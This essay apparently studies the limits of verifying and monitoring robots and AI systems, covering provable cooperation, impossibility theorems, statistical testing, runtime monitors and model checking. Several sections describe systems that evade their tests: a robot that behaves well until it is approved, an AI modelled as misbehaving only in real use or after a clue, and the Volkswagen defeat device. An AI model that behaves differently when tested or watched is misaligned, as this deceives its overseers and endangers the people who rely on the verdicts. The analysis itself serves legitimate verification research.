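Critch proves that the argument still works when the proofs are limited in length, provided the limit is large enough. It works even for dissimilar programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches for proofs up to a length that grows fast enough with the length of the other's program.

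Whether self-reference prevents a checker from answering correctly depends on what the robot does with the answer. Program A and FairBot both consult a checker about a program like themselves. Program A does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, so the proof is correct.

This is far from a practical method for robots. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a FairBot that tried them one by one would never finish checking even very short proofs. A real robot would need a much better search method or a proof supplied by the other robot. If the limit is too low, two FairBots that would otherwise have cooperated will both send nothing and lose the benefit of cooperating, even though the answer "not proved" is never false.

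### Whether the observer must accept every program

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann argue that the programming system would not be universal enough if programmers could not make the simple changes that turn an existing program into A. But they also advise anyone verifying such properties in practice to limit which programs are allowed. A hospital that buys all its robots from one trusted maker may never encounter a program like A.

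Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs give an idea of how often ordinary programs are hard to judge. The programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, ran on a simple machine that stores numbers in a few registers. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, from 4 to 4,096, and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then.

Pérez-Acle compared these verdicts with each program's true status, which was determined independently of the test. That status was known if, for example, the program stopped, returned to an earlier configuration or contained no forbidden instruction. The results leave out programs whose status remained unknown.

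Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. At every program length, the median unsafe program first misbehaved between steps 2 and 6. The test wrongly permitted 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs after 8 steps, 2.9% after 16 and 0.2% after 32. After 64 steps it missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and from 128 steps onwards it missed none.

Confidentiality was harder to test because the requirement doesn't restrict how fast a program publishes its values. The test wrongly rejected 5,433 compliant programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. Each published the same endless sequence whatever the secret, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so whenever the test stopped, one run had published more values than the other.

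Pérez-Acle concludes from the safety results that the obstruction is adversarial and not typical. This is plausible for robots that defy a checker, since a random program of 24 instructions is very unlikely to contain a copy of the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. The experiment is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that is merely late, because the random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7. A simple loop that counts down from 7 before performing the forbidden operation, written the way Pérez-Acle writes such loops elsewhere in the paper, performs it at step 17. The latest first violation in the sample was at step 123.

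Engineers use much larger numbers in timers, dates and counters. Pérez-Acle also tested a program that checks whether every square number is below one million and performs the forbidden operation when it finds one that isn't. It did so at step 1,001, after about eight times as many steps as any program in the random sample took. The delivery robot that starts sending "go right" after a thousand deliveries is similar, and its programmer may not have intended any harm.

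## Testing a robot before giving a verdict

A test that ends after 900 deliveries cannot detect that a robot will start sending "go right" after 1,000. An inspector who also has the robot's program can find the delivery counter and judge what the robot will do when it reaches that point. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen asked whether testing a robot and inspecting its program would always be enough to reach a verdict.

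An interactive verifier, or P-verifier, receives a robot's complete program and then tests the robot in rounds. In each round, it chooses an input the robot could encounter in its surroundings and observes the response. After finitely many rounds, it stops and answers "yes" if it judges that the robot satisfies property P in all its runs, and "no" otherwise. The robot can observe the verifier's progress throughout and receives the verdict.

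Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that if P is non-trivial and regular (roughly, earlier idling or activity cannot cancel a violation), no P-verifier gives the correct verdict on every robot. This holds even if the verifier is not an algorithm and the robots have limited computing power. The theorem about P-modules might not apply to an observer with more memory than any robot, but this result applies however much memory the verifier has, because the robot doesn't have to work out the verdict for itself.

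### A robot that waits for its verdict

Robot A satisfies the property "A never drives into the junction and stops there while another robot is waiting to cross" if it stays parked in its charging bay.

1. Suppose V is a P-verifier that is always right. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen require V to give the same answer about a robot whichever test it chooses.
2. The proof uses what they call a primed condition. Such a condition holds automatically until a verifier has connected and stopped, and from then on it holds only if some other condition C does. Here C is "the verifier answered 'no'". The primed condition Z therefore becomes false exactly when V stops and answers "yes", and it stays false.
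3. Since P is non-trivial, some robot N violates it. N might be a robot that stops in the middle of the junction to recalculate its route, whoever is waiting.
4. Write a program for A that keeps it parked while Z holds and makes it work like N once Z is false. Connect V to A.
5. If V answers "yes", Z becomes false and A starts to work like N. In some run it blocks B, so A does not satisfy P and V is wrong.
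6. If V answers "no", A stays parked. V could still be right if A blocked somebody in another run, but A does that only after a "yes", and V answers "no" about A whichever test it chooses. No run of A violates P, so V is wrong again.

If idle robots violate P, as they do when P is "answer every request", A instead starts out as a compliant robot and goes idle after a "yes".

A robot that stayed parked throughout its test would make any inspector suspicious. With the junction rule, however, A could instead spend the test delivering trays and giving way to everyone, and a later blockage would still break the rule.

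A must also react only to V's verdict, which the published proof assumes without stating. If another verifier's mistaken approval could also trigger A, then A would block other robots in some runs, and V's "no" would be correct.

### If the robot never learns the verdict

The proof no longer works if A can detect that its test has ended but not what V decided. A could block the junction after every test, but V has the program, so V can correctly answer "no".

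Whether an algorithmic verifier can always be right depends on the robots' memory. If their memory is limited, a verifier with enough time and memory could work through all of a robot's states, and for a rule like the one about the junction it would always reach the right answer. If their memory is unlimited, the analogue of Rice's theorem still rules out every algorithmic verifier. Testing doesn't help such a verifier, because an algorithm that has the program can simulate the tests.

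Secrecy also fails if V is an algorithm small enough for A to run. A can then work out the verdict the same way as the robot that consults a P-module. A needs to simulate only one test, since V would give the same answer after any other test.

In practice, it is hard to hide a verdict from a robot. Inspectors normally send back the robots that fail, so a program can treat a month of ordinary deliveries as a sign that the robot passed. Manufacturers have used delays in a similar way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a later firmware update. The rejections began several months after the update, which made the change harder to detect.

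### If different tests may give different answers

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit that their consistency requirement is "quite strong", and ordinary testing does not meet it. An inspector who fails a robot only after seeing a blockage may pass A after one set of test drives and fail it after another.

Requiring consistency adds nothing if V has to be right after every test it could have chosen, because A either satisfies P or doesn't, and the right verdict is the same whichever test V runs. Dropping consistency therefore means accepting a verifier that is sometimes wrong, and the interesting question is how often it is wrong.

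A might block the junction very rarely. V is always wrong to answer "yes" about A. But a "no" is correct as long as V would have answered "yes" after some other test, because A would then have blocked the junction. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider only deterministic verifiers, but suppose V draws a random number and answers "yes" about A one time in a million. Its "no" is correct the other 999,999 times because A would block the junction in a run that will almost certainly never happen.

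A P-module that tossed coins could predict correctly with probability at most one half against the robot built to defy it. V differs because it judges all the runs A could have, so a single bad run justifies a "no", whereas a P-module must predict the one instruction A is about to send.

### If conduct after the verdict does not count

If P covered only what A does during the test, V would have seen everything relevant by the time it stopped. For a rule whose violations are immediately visible, V could then report what it saw, and the theorem would not hold. But that verdict would be of little use to the hospital, which tests A to find out how it will behave later.

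A better change to the question is to have the inspector ask whether A would comply if it were approved. For the robot in the proof, the answer is "no", and this remains correct after V gives it, because it describes what A would have done after a "yes". V rejects A, A stays parked, and there is no contradiction. Under the original definition this "no" is an error, since A never blocks anybody, but most inspectors would willingly accept that error.

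A large enough verifier can answer the new question for robots with limited memory by simulating an approval and studying what follows. No algorithm can answer it in general for robots with unlimited memory, because an approved robot could make its behavior depend on whether some machine halts.

### Inputs nobody tried

A robot can pass its test and misbehave later even if the verdict has no effect on its behavior. Suppose A blocks the junction only when two other robots and a stretcher arrive together, because its programmer never thought of that case. If the inspector never tries that combination, A's test drives look the same as those of a faultless robot.

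Ordinary testing can miss a fault because the inspector doesn't know enough about the robot. The right input would expose the fault, and a careful reading of the program might too. In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem, the verifier V has A's program and can choose any inputs, but it still fails because A's behavior depends on V's verdict, which V can give only by finishing its check.

### A car that recognised its test

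Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The EPA brought a case over about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

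The cars only had to detect signs of a test, so they were simpler than the robot in the proof, and an inspector with access to the software might have found the routine responsible. The case is evidence that a large manufacturer will build such a machine and can avoid being caught for years.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) blames the rules, which prescribed a single, precisely defined test. Engineers could easily identify what was particular to that test and switch off the emission cleaning under all other conditions. An acceptance test in which A always meets the same robot at the same junction at nine in the morning would have the same weakness. A week after first accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, its term for equipment that bypasses or disables required emissions controls.

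*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) presents a method for catching such devices without access to the software. The tester drives the official test and then slightly different versions of it. The car's behaviour counts as honest if its emissions stay within a distance κₒ of the official result whenever its speed stays within a distance κᵢ of the official profile. Both distances are fixed in advance. The researchers ran tests of this kind with a real car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive on the spot. The hospital could similarly vary the hour, the corridor and the other robot. But the method covers only inputs within κᵢ of the official test, so a device that cheats only in very different conditions would still pass.

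### What a series of flawless tests supports

An inspector can also settle for the weaker claim that A rarely fails. Suppose that A blocks another robot with probability p on each crossing, independently of other crossings, and that it blocks none in n test crossings.

1. The probability of n crossings without a blockage is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Let u be the value of p that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. If p were greater than u, a flawless series would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.
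3. Solving for u gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
4. Taking logarithms instead gives n · ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u ≈ 3/n.

So p is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

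Nine hundred flawless crossings give an upper bound on A's blockage rate of 3/900, or one in 300 crossings. If A makes 200 crossings a day, it could still cause a blockage every day and a half. The inspector would need about 300,000 flawless crossings to bring the bound down to one in 100,000.

The amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical for serious accidents. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) gives a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour as the standard for safety-critical systems.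 By the rule of three, one robot would have to work for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure to support the claim that it meets this standard.

"95% confidence" does not mean that A has a 95% chance of being this good. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) contrasts it with Bayesian confidence, which is a probability of that kind but requires an assumption, made before the test, about how reliable the robot is likely to be. Suppose every robot on the market either never fails or is faulty and fails 1% of the time. A faulty robot has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If half the robots on the market are faulty, one that passes this test has a 4.7% chance of being faulty. If 99% of them are faulty, that chance is 83%.

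The bound also holds only for the conditions that the tests represent. Engineers describe normal use by an operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a probability distribution over the inputs expected in operation. Suppose another robot is waiting at one crossing in ten, but the inspector runs all 3,000 tests at night, when no other robots are there. A could not have failed any of these tests, yet it may block the junction every time another robot is waiting, which would be a failure rate of 10% in normal use. The inspector can test busy crossings more often than they occur in normal use, but then has to weight the results by how often each kind of crossing occurs. Other robots are part of the profile too, so the bound may no longer hold when a contractor brings in a new model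 of robot.

The trials in real tests are also rarely fully independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that monitors a self-driving car and decides when to intervene. They call the assumption of independent, identically distributed trials "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions can affect one another. A hundred crossings behind the same slow robot provide less evidence than a hundred on different days. They also show that logs that record failures but not their type, such as false alarm or missed danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

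The bound also assumes that the probability of failure stays the same, which is not true of the robot with the delivery counter.

Deliberate cheating distorts the statistics less if the robot cannot tell a test from real use. Kovařík and colleagues model a system that its makers will use 10,000 times if it first passes 1,000 tests. The system gains only from acts of misbehaviour in use, and it cannot recognise or remember the tests. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, about one time in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it will misbehave about ten times over the 10,000 uses. That rate is a third of the maximum that the rule of three gives after 1,000 flawless tests, so the inspector's bound still holds despite the cheating.

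The result changes if real use sometimes contains a clue that never appears in a test, such as a patient's name on a tray. A system that is likely enough to meet such a clue does best by behaving perfectly until it sees one. It therefore passes every test, and running more of the same tests makes no difference.

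## What an observer can settle by watching robots interact

A monitor follows a single run and reports after each event what the record so far establishes. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes the usual scheme, which has three verdicts:

- "Satisfied" means that every possible continuation of the record meets the requirement.
- "Violated" means that every possible continuation breaks it.
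- "Not yet known" means that some continuations meet it and others break it.

A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is permanent, because a longer record can only rule out possible continuations, not add new ones. A verdict of "not yet known" may change at the next event, or it may never change.

A requirement is monitorable if a verdict always remains possible. That is, every finite beginning α of a run has some finite continuation β after which the monitor would report "satisfied" or "violated" for αβ. Bollig credits this idea to Pnueli and Zaks, who introduced it in 2006, and the three-valued treatment of temporal logic to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart.

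Every safety property is monitorable. If a stretch of observed behavior has not broken the property, either some continuation would break it at an identifiable point, or no continuation would and the monitor can report "satisfied". Some liveness properties are also monitorable, such as "B eventually gets through". After any stretch, B can still get through, and the monitor would report "satisfied" when it did, though it could never report "violated".

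### A monitor for the junction

Bollig builds monitors as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and switch between them as events arrive. Three states are enough to check the rule "A never enters the junction while B is in it".

| Current state | B enters | B leaves | A enters | A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B outside | B inside | B outside | B outside | B outside |
| B inside | B inside | B outside | Violated | B inside |
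| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose both robots start outside the junction.

| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | B outside | Not yet known |
| B enters | B inside | Not yet known |
| A leaves | B inside | Not yet known |
| A enters | Violated | Violated |
| B leaves | Violated | Violated |

After the second event, both robots are in the junction. A has not broken the rule, because it was there before B. A monitor for "A and B are never in the junction together" would also have to track whether A is inside.

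This monitor can never report "satisfied", because A could always break the rule later. If the monitor had a model of what the robots can do, it could ignore any future behavior that the model rules out. For example, if A is programmed to park permanently at the end of its shift, the monitor can report "satisfied" as soon as A parks, though that verdict depends on the model being right.

### Requests, grants and deadlines

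No record can settle whether "every request to pass is eventually granted", because after any stretch of watching, robot A could still grant all outstanding and future requests or never grant the next one. A monitor would report "not yet known" after every event. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring such a requirement futile.

A deadline, such as five seconds for each grant, solves the problem by turning the requirement into a safety property. The monitor then needs a clock, because a missed deadline produces no event for it to observe.

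Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, prove a rule for recognising such requirements from their formulas. They use metric temporal logic, in which the operator **U** ("until") can carry a time limit. A monitor can catch every violation if each **U** without a limit stands under an odd number of negations. In outline, the requirement with the deadline is

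¬(true **U** (request ∧ ¬(true **U**≤5 grant)))

or "it never happens that a request comes and no grant follows within five seconds". Only the outer **U** lacks a limit, and it stands under one negation, so the rule applies. Without the deadline, the inner **U** lacks a limit too. It stands under two negations, so the rule no longer guarantees anything.

Researchers use "monitorable" in different senses. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that Pnueli and Zaks's definition allows a weaker reading, in which a verdict need only be possible after at least one sequence of events, not every one. Take the requirement "if A is the first robot through the junction, B must get through again and again without end". If B goes first, the monitor reports "satisfied" immediately. If A goes first, no later event can settle whether the requirement is met. The requirement is therefore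 monitorable only in the weaker sense.

Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a monitor must catch every violation or confirm every success. "Either B eventually gets through or A's warning light stays on forever" meets the usual definition, because B could still get through at any time. But if the light goes out and B never gets through, the monitor will never report the violation. An inspector told that a requirement is monitorable should therefore ask whether a verdict is guaranteed or only possible.

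Grosen and colleagues show that if a deterministic timed automaton describes a real-time requirement, an algorithm can determine whether the requirement is monitorable, in either the usual or the weaker sense. The algorithm can also calculate the earliest time a verdict could come. Nondeterministic automata can express more requirements, but the researchers prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a requirement described by one is monitorable.

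### How much a monitor has to remember

The junction monitor needs three states however long the robots run. Other rules need more memory. Suppose A issues passes to B, B uses up one pass per crossing, and B must never cross without a pass. If A may issue any number of passes in advance, no finite automaton can check this:

1. Suppose a monitor has m states. Consider the m + 1 histories in which A has issued 0, 1, 2, and so on up to m passes, and B has not yet crossed.
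2. Two of these histories, with i and j passes, must leave the monitor in the same state. Let i be the smaller number.
3. Now let B cross j times. This is allowed after j passes but not after i.
4. The monitor gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

If the hospital never lets B hold more than three unused passes, a finite automaton with five states is enough, one for each count from 0 to 3 and one for "violated".

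*A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) studies monitors that store whole numbers in registers and carry out a limited number of instructions per event. Some can only add one to a register, copy or reset it, and test whether two registers are equal. Each extra register lets these monitors check some requirement that they could not check with fewer. The proof shows that with fewer registers, a monitor would have to distinguish more histories than its registers could represent.

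A monitor that can add registers together can check more properties. To check that the average number of waiting robots never exceeds five, it stores the number now waiting, a running total r of that number and the elapsed time t, and checks that r ≤ 5t. Ferrère and colleagues prove that six registers with addition are enough to check every safety property whose violations a computer could detect, but the monitor may report a violation long after it happens. If it must report violations immediately, it cannot check that no pass number ever repeats, even if it can also multiply.

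The monitor may also have to check that only the robot that received a pass uses it. If new robots keep arriving, the monitor cannot have a separate state for each one. *Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) addresses a similar problem in software that keeps creating new objects. It uses registers that hold identities instead of counts.

Hyperproperties, which compare runs, can require much more memory. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two cases. If A must send the same messages in every run, the monitor can store the first run and compare all later runs with it. But in the morphine example, A must send the same messages only when the non-secret inputs are the same. The monitor must then store A's messages for every pattern of these inputs it has encountered, because any pattern may recur. Finkbeiner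 and colleagues save memory by storing the shared beginnings of runs only once and discarding a run if another stored run already covers all its requirements for future runs.

Some hyperproperties, such as generalized noninterference, require certain runs to exist. No amount of memory would let an observer settle whether they hold, because a missing run could still appear later. Finkbeiner and colleagues find that most requirements with this "for all, there exists" structure are not monitorable if the number of runs is unlimited. They suggest fixing the number in advance, but the verdict then covers only those runs.

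Comparing records can expose a leak that no single record shows. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed in a website for managing academic conferences. The site listed an author's submitted papers in a table, where the session column read "not yet assigned" for an accepted paper and was blank for a rejected one. Of two papers whose results were still pending, one also read "not yet assigned" and the other was blank, so the author could work out the secret decisions.

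### When sensors miss or merge events

The junction monitor above receives every event in full. Suppose instead that a sensor detects that a robot has entered the junction, but not which one. The monitor then has to list every state the robots could be in, which Cui and colleagues call a state estimate.

If two robots enter and neither leaves, either A entered first and no robot broke the rule, or B entered first and A broke it. The verdict stays "not yet known" unless a later event reveals the order. The same sensor is enough to check the rule that A and B are never in the junction together, because the order doesn't matter for that rule.

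Sometimes the observer cannot detect the misconduct itself and has to infer it from what follows. Suppose A can misdirect B over a radio channel that the observer cannot hear. Bollig's examples of hidden faults suggest three possible outcomes:

- B appears in the right corridor exactly two steps after being misdirected, and never otherwise. The observer always finds out within two steps.
- B appears there eventually, but may take any length of time. The observer always finds out, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take.
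- B drives the same route whether or not A has misdirected it. The observer never finds out.

An observer can fail to detect a misdirection within D steps exactly when two possible runs look the same to the observer until D steps after the misdirection, and robot A has misdirected robot B in only one of them. Given a finite model of the robots, an algorithm can search for such a pair in polynomial time, so engineers can test a proposed set of sensors before installing it.

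The channel between the sensors and the monitor can also lose, repeat, corrupt or reorder reports. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) consider such channels in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*. They mention that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that gaps in drone telemetry can cause false readings.

If robot B leaves the junction and robot A then enters, but the two reports arrive in the opposite order, the junction monitor raises a false alarm. If the report that B has entered is lost, the monitor may miss a violation. A report that arrives twice in a row does no harm, because the second copy doesn't change the monitor's state, but it would cause a monitor that counts passes to count the same pass twice.

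How much an observer can infer also depends on what they know of the robot's plan. Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018), in *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge*, describe a robot that inspects a nuclear facility. The robot has to find out which of two reactor types the facility contains, because the type determines where it must take a measurement. Outside observers must not learn the type. They receive the robot's actions and sensor readings through a channel that can make different events look alike.

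Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of observer. One knows the robot's exact plan, another knows that the plan is one of several, a third knows only that the robot is pursuing its goal, and the last knows nothing about the plan. An observer who knows more can rule out more runs, so it learns more from the same signals. To keep its secret from an intruder, the robot may even have to drive in a loop that doesn't help its task. An inspector with the same sensors as the intruder would learn just as little. To rule out covert coordination between robots A and B, the inspector may therefore need better sensors or access to their plans.

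### Several observers

In a large building, no single observer sees the whole group. Suppose two cameras watch different corridors and do not exchange recordings. Bollig's examples of this situation can be retold for the hospital:

| What B does | What one camera can establish alone | What neither camera can establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| If misdirected, passes exactly one of the cameras; otherwise passes neither | That A misdirected B, if B passes | That A has not misdirected B, because B may have passed the other camera |
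| If misdirected, passes neither camera; otherwise passes exactly one | That A has not misdirected B, if B passes | That A misdirected B, because B may have passed the other camera |

Bollig proves that a single observer who can always detect a fault within D steps can also always confirm, D steps later, that there was none, and vice versa. The table shows that this is not true of several observers who don't share their records. In both rows, combining the cameras' recordings would be enough to establish everything.

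Observers who pool their records also have to agree on the order of events. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) relies on a clock that all observers share. Suppose instead that two cameras have separate clocks, which may differ by 0.2 seconds. If one camera records B leaving the junction at 1.2 seconds past nine and the other records A entering at 1.1 seconds past, the recordings do not show whether A broke the rule by entering before B left.

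Observers can also fail. If any of them may stop working at any moment, no observer can wait for all the others to report. Each must give an opinion based on the reports it has collected so far, and a fixed rule then combines the opinions into a verdict. This may require more possible opinions than "yes" and "no".

Suppose two observers check whether B has returned any pass that A issued to it. The verdict should be right for all the reports they have collected between them. Because either observer may turn out to be the only one working, each opinion must also be right for that observer's own reports. An observer with no reports therefore answers "yes", one that knows only that A issued a pass answers "no", and one that also knows B returned it answers "yes". Two situations then look the same:

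- One observer has no reports and answers "yes". The other knows that A issued a pass and answers "no". The verdict should be "no".
- One observer knows that A issued a pass and B returned it, and answers "yes". The other knows only that A issued it, and answers "no". The verdict should be "yes".

The rule receives one "yes" and one "no" both times, so it gives the same verdict both times and is wrong once. Allowing a third opinion, "yes, and B has returned the pass", solves the problem. Pierre Fraigniaud, Sergio Rajsbaum and Corentin Travers proved in 2014 that the number of opinions needed can grow with the number of observers. For every k up to n, there is a requirement for which n observers need at least k different opinions to monitor it, and k + 1 are enough.

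Research on monitoring actual groups of robots is still at an early stage. *STL-GO* (2025) presents a logic for systems with several networks, such as one showing which robots can sense each other and another showing which can exchange messages. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no access to a robot's software, but its laboratory test involved one robot in a labyrinth. The paper leaves teams with collision and communication constraints to future work.

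### Detecting a violation and preventing one

The junction monitor reports a violation when A enters, which is too late to keep A out. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that a monitor that detects an error can halt the robot so that a person can intervene. This may limit the damage, but preventing the violation requires a warning early enough to stop A from entering.

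Suppose A approaches at speed v, the alarm takes time t to reach its brakes, and the brakes slow it at a constant rate a. A then travels a further

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, d is 0.3 + 1.125, or about 1.4 metres. Stopping takes 1.7 seconds.

The monitor therefore needs a rule whose violation it can report while A still has time to stop, such as "A never comes within 1.5 metres of the junction at this speed while B is in it". B could still enter just after A has crossed the 1.5-metre line, so B also needs a rule against entering once A is that close.

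The faster robots move, the earlier a monitor has to warn of a collision. At full speed, Ocado's robots at Erith travelled about 40 centimetres between two messages from the control system, while the gap between robots could be only a few millimetres. A monitor that waited until two robots were dangerously close would have no time to prevent a collision, so the control system has to keep their planned routes apart.

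A monitor with a model of the robots can sometimes warn that a rule will be broken before it happens. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines this kind of prediction with a check that the system conforms to its model. One of several definitions of predictability that Bollig discusses requires the observer to know that a violation will happen at least D steps before it does. If D steps last longer than it takes to stop the robot, the warning comes in time.

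This definition is hard to meet because the observer "knows" that a violation will happen only if it happens in every run that fits the record. As long as A might still brake on its own, the observer does not know that A will enter the junction. The observer can be certain only once nothing in the model can prevent the violation, and by then only something outside the model, such as an emergency stop, can prevent it. A device that must reliably prevent violations therefore has to act when they are only possible, so it will sometimes stop a robot that would have behaved well.

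Harmful instructions are easier to stop than moving robots. If robot A tells robot B to "go right" towards the technician, A breaks the rule about instructions several seconds before B reaches anyone. A monitor that only listens can use those seconds to stop B, while a governor that checks each complete instruction can block it before B receives it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers both monitoring and enforcement for actions in ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. Actions are longer tasks that one program asks another to carry out.

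Checks can also come before robots commit to a plan. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes this for industrial robots on long missions, using a shared online record that includes temporary constraints. Such a check can prevent a conflict before any robot moves, but it is only as reliable as the record. If robot B is stuck in a junction and the record still shows it in its charging bay, the check will approve a plan that sends robot A into B.

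## The cost of checking robots with finite memory

A monitor judges only the run that actually happens. If the robots and their surroundings have finitely many states, an observer who has the programs can judge every possible run, by listing the group's joint states. A joint state records what every robot holds in memory, where each robot is, which messages are on their way and what the surroundings are like. All the joint states together form the state space. The search works as follows:

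1. Write down every joint state in which the group can start.
2. Take a joint state from the list and work out every joint state that could come next, allowing for all possible inputs and every order in which the robots might act.
3. Add the new ones to the list.
4. Repeat until the list stops growing, which must happen because the state space is finite.

The rule "A and B are never in the junction together" holds exactly when no joint state on the list has both robots in the junction. To check the rule "B eventually gets through", the observer looks for a loop of joint states that the group can enter and repeat forever without B ever getting through. Every endless run in a finite state space returns to an earlier joint state, so if no such loop exists, B always gets through.

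Both kinds of requirement are therefore decidable for a fixed group. An observer can check even a group that includes the robot that embeds its checker, as long as the observer's computer is large enough to search the whole group's state space.

Two robots with finite memory form a finite system only if the number of unread messages between them is also limited. Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo showed in 1983 that two finite-state machines can imitate any Turing machine if the queues between them can grow without limit.

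### How fast the list grows

Suppose robots move on a 10 by 10 grid and each has 8 internal states. One robot then has 100 × 8 = 800 possible states, and each additional robot multiplies the number of joint states by 800. Engineers call this growth state explosion.

| Group | Joint states | Time to visit them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three robots on the grid | 5 × 10⁸ | Half a second |
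| Ten robots on the grid | 10²⁹ | About 3 trillion years |
| Forty robots on the grid | 10¹¹⁶ | About 4 × 10⁹⁹ years |
| Two robots with 64 bits of memory each | 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

These totals are upper limits because they include joint states that the group can never reach, such as those with two robots on one square. Engineers can also treat joint states as the same if they differ only by swapping identical robots. For ten identical robots, this divides the total by up to 10!, or about 3.6 million, which still leaves about 3 × 10²².

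Checking therefore still takes a lot of computation when the robots' memory is limited. Rakib (2011) studied software agents with limits on time, memory and communication in *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, and concluded that a standard model checker was unlikely to cope with problems of reasonable size. Rakib reduced the number of possible next steps by replacing some agents with a short description of their outward behaviour, and by using what the designer knows about the order in which an agent reasons.

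### Why model checking is PSPACE-complete

A model checker for linear temporal logic takes time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of joint states and exponentially with the length of the requirement. Requirements are usually short, so the main problem is the number of joint states, which can grow exponentially with the size of the programs that generate them.

The problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of those programs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² bits for an n-bit input. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it.

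To show that model checking belongs to PSPACE, the observer has to search without storing the list. Walter Savitch published a way of doing this in 1970. To find out whether the group can get from joint state s to joint state t in at most 2ᵏ steps:

1. If k is 0, check directly whether s and t are the same or t can come straight after s.
2. Otherwise, try every joint state m as a halfway point.
3. For each m, find out by the same method whether the group can get from s to m in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Then reuse the memory to find out whether it can get from m to t in as many.
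4. Answer "yes" if some m passes both tests.

For the two 64-bit robots, k starts at 128, because no route needs more than 2¹²⁸ steps. Each of the 128 levels stores three joint states of 128 bits, so the search needs only about 6 kilobytes of memory. But it may have to call itself around 2¹⁶⁵¹² times, which would take far too long to be practical.

The other half of the proof shows that model checking is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE:

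1. Take any Turing machine T that uses at most n cells of its tape on input x, where n is polynomial in the length of x.
2. Put n robots in a row, one for each cell. Each robot remembers the symbol in its cell, whether T's head is there and, if so, what internal state T is in.
3. In each cycle, the robot with the head changes its symbol as T would. It then sends T's new internal state to the neighbour on the left or right, which takes over the head.
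4. A robot sounds an alarm if T accepts x.
5. The rule "no robot ever sounds the alarm" therefore holds exactly when T does not accept x.

A fast method for checking such rows would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. The difficulty comes entirely from the combination of robots, since each one has only a handful of states and communicates only with its neighbours, and an inspector could understand any one of them in minutes.

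The same is true of quantified Boolean formulas, which make statements such as "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, ...". *Structure-Aware Lower Bounds and Broadening the Horizon of Tractability for QBF* describes evaluating them as the prototypical PSPACE-complete problem. Evaluating them remains PSPACE-complete even when the formulas have constant treewidth, meaning that their variables are linked in a nearly tree-like pattern.

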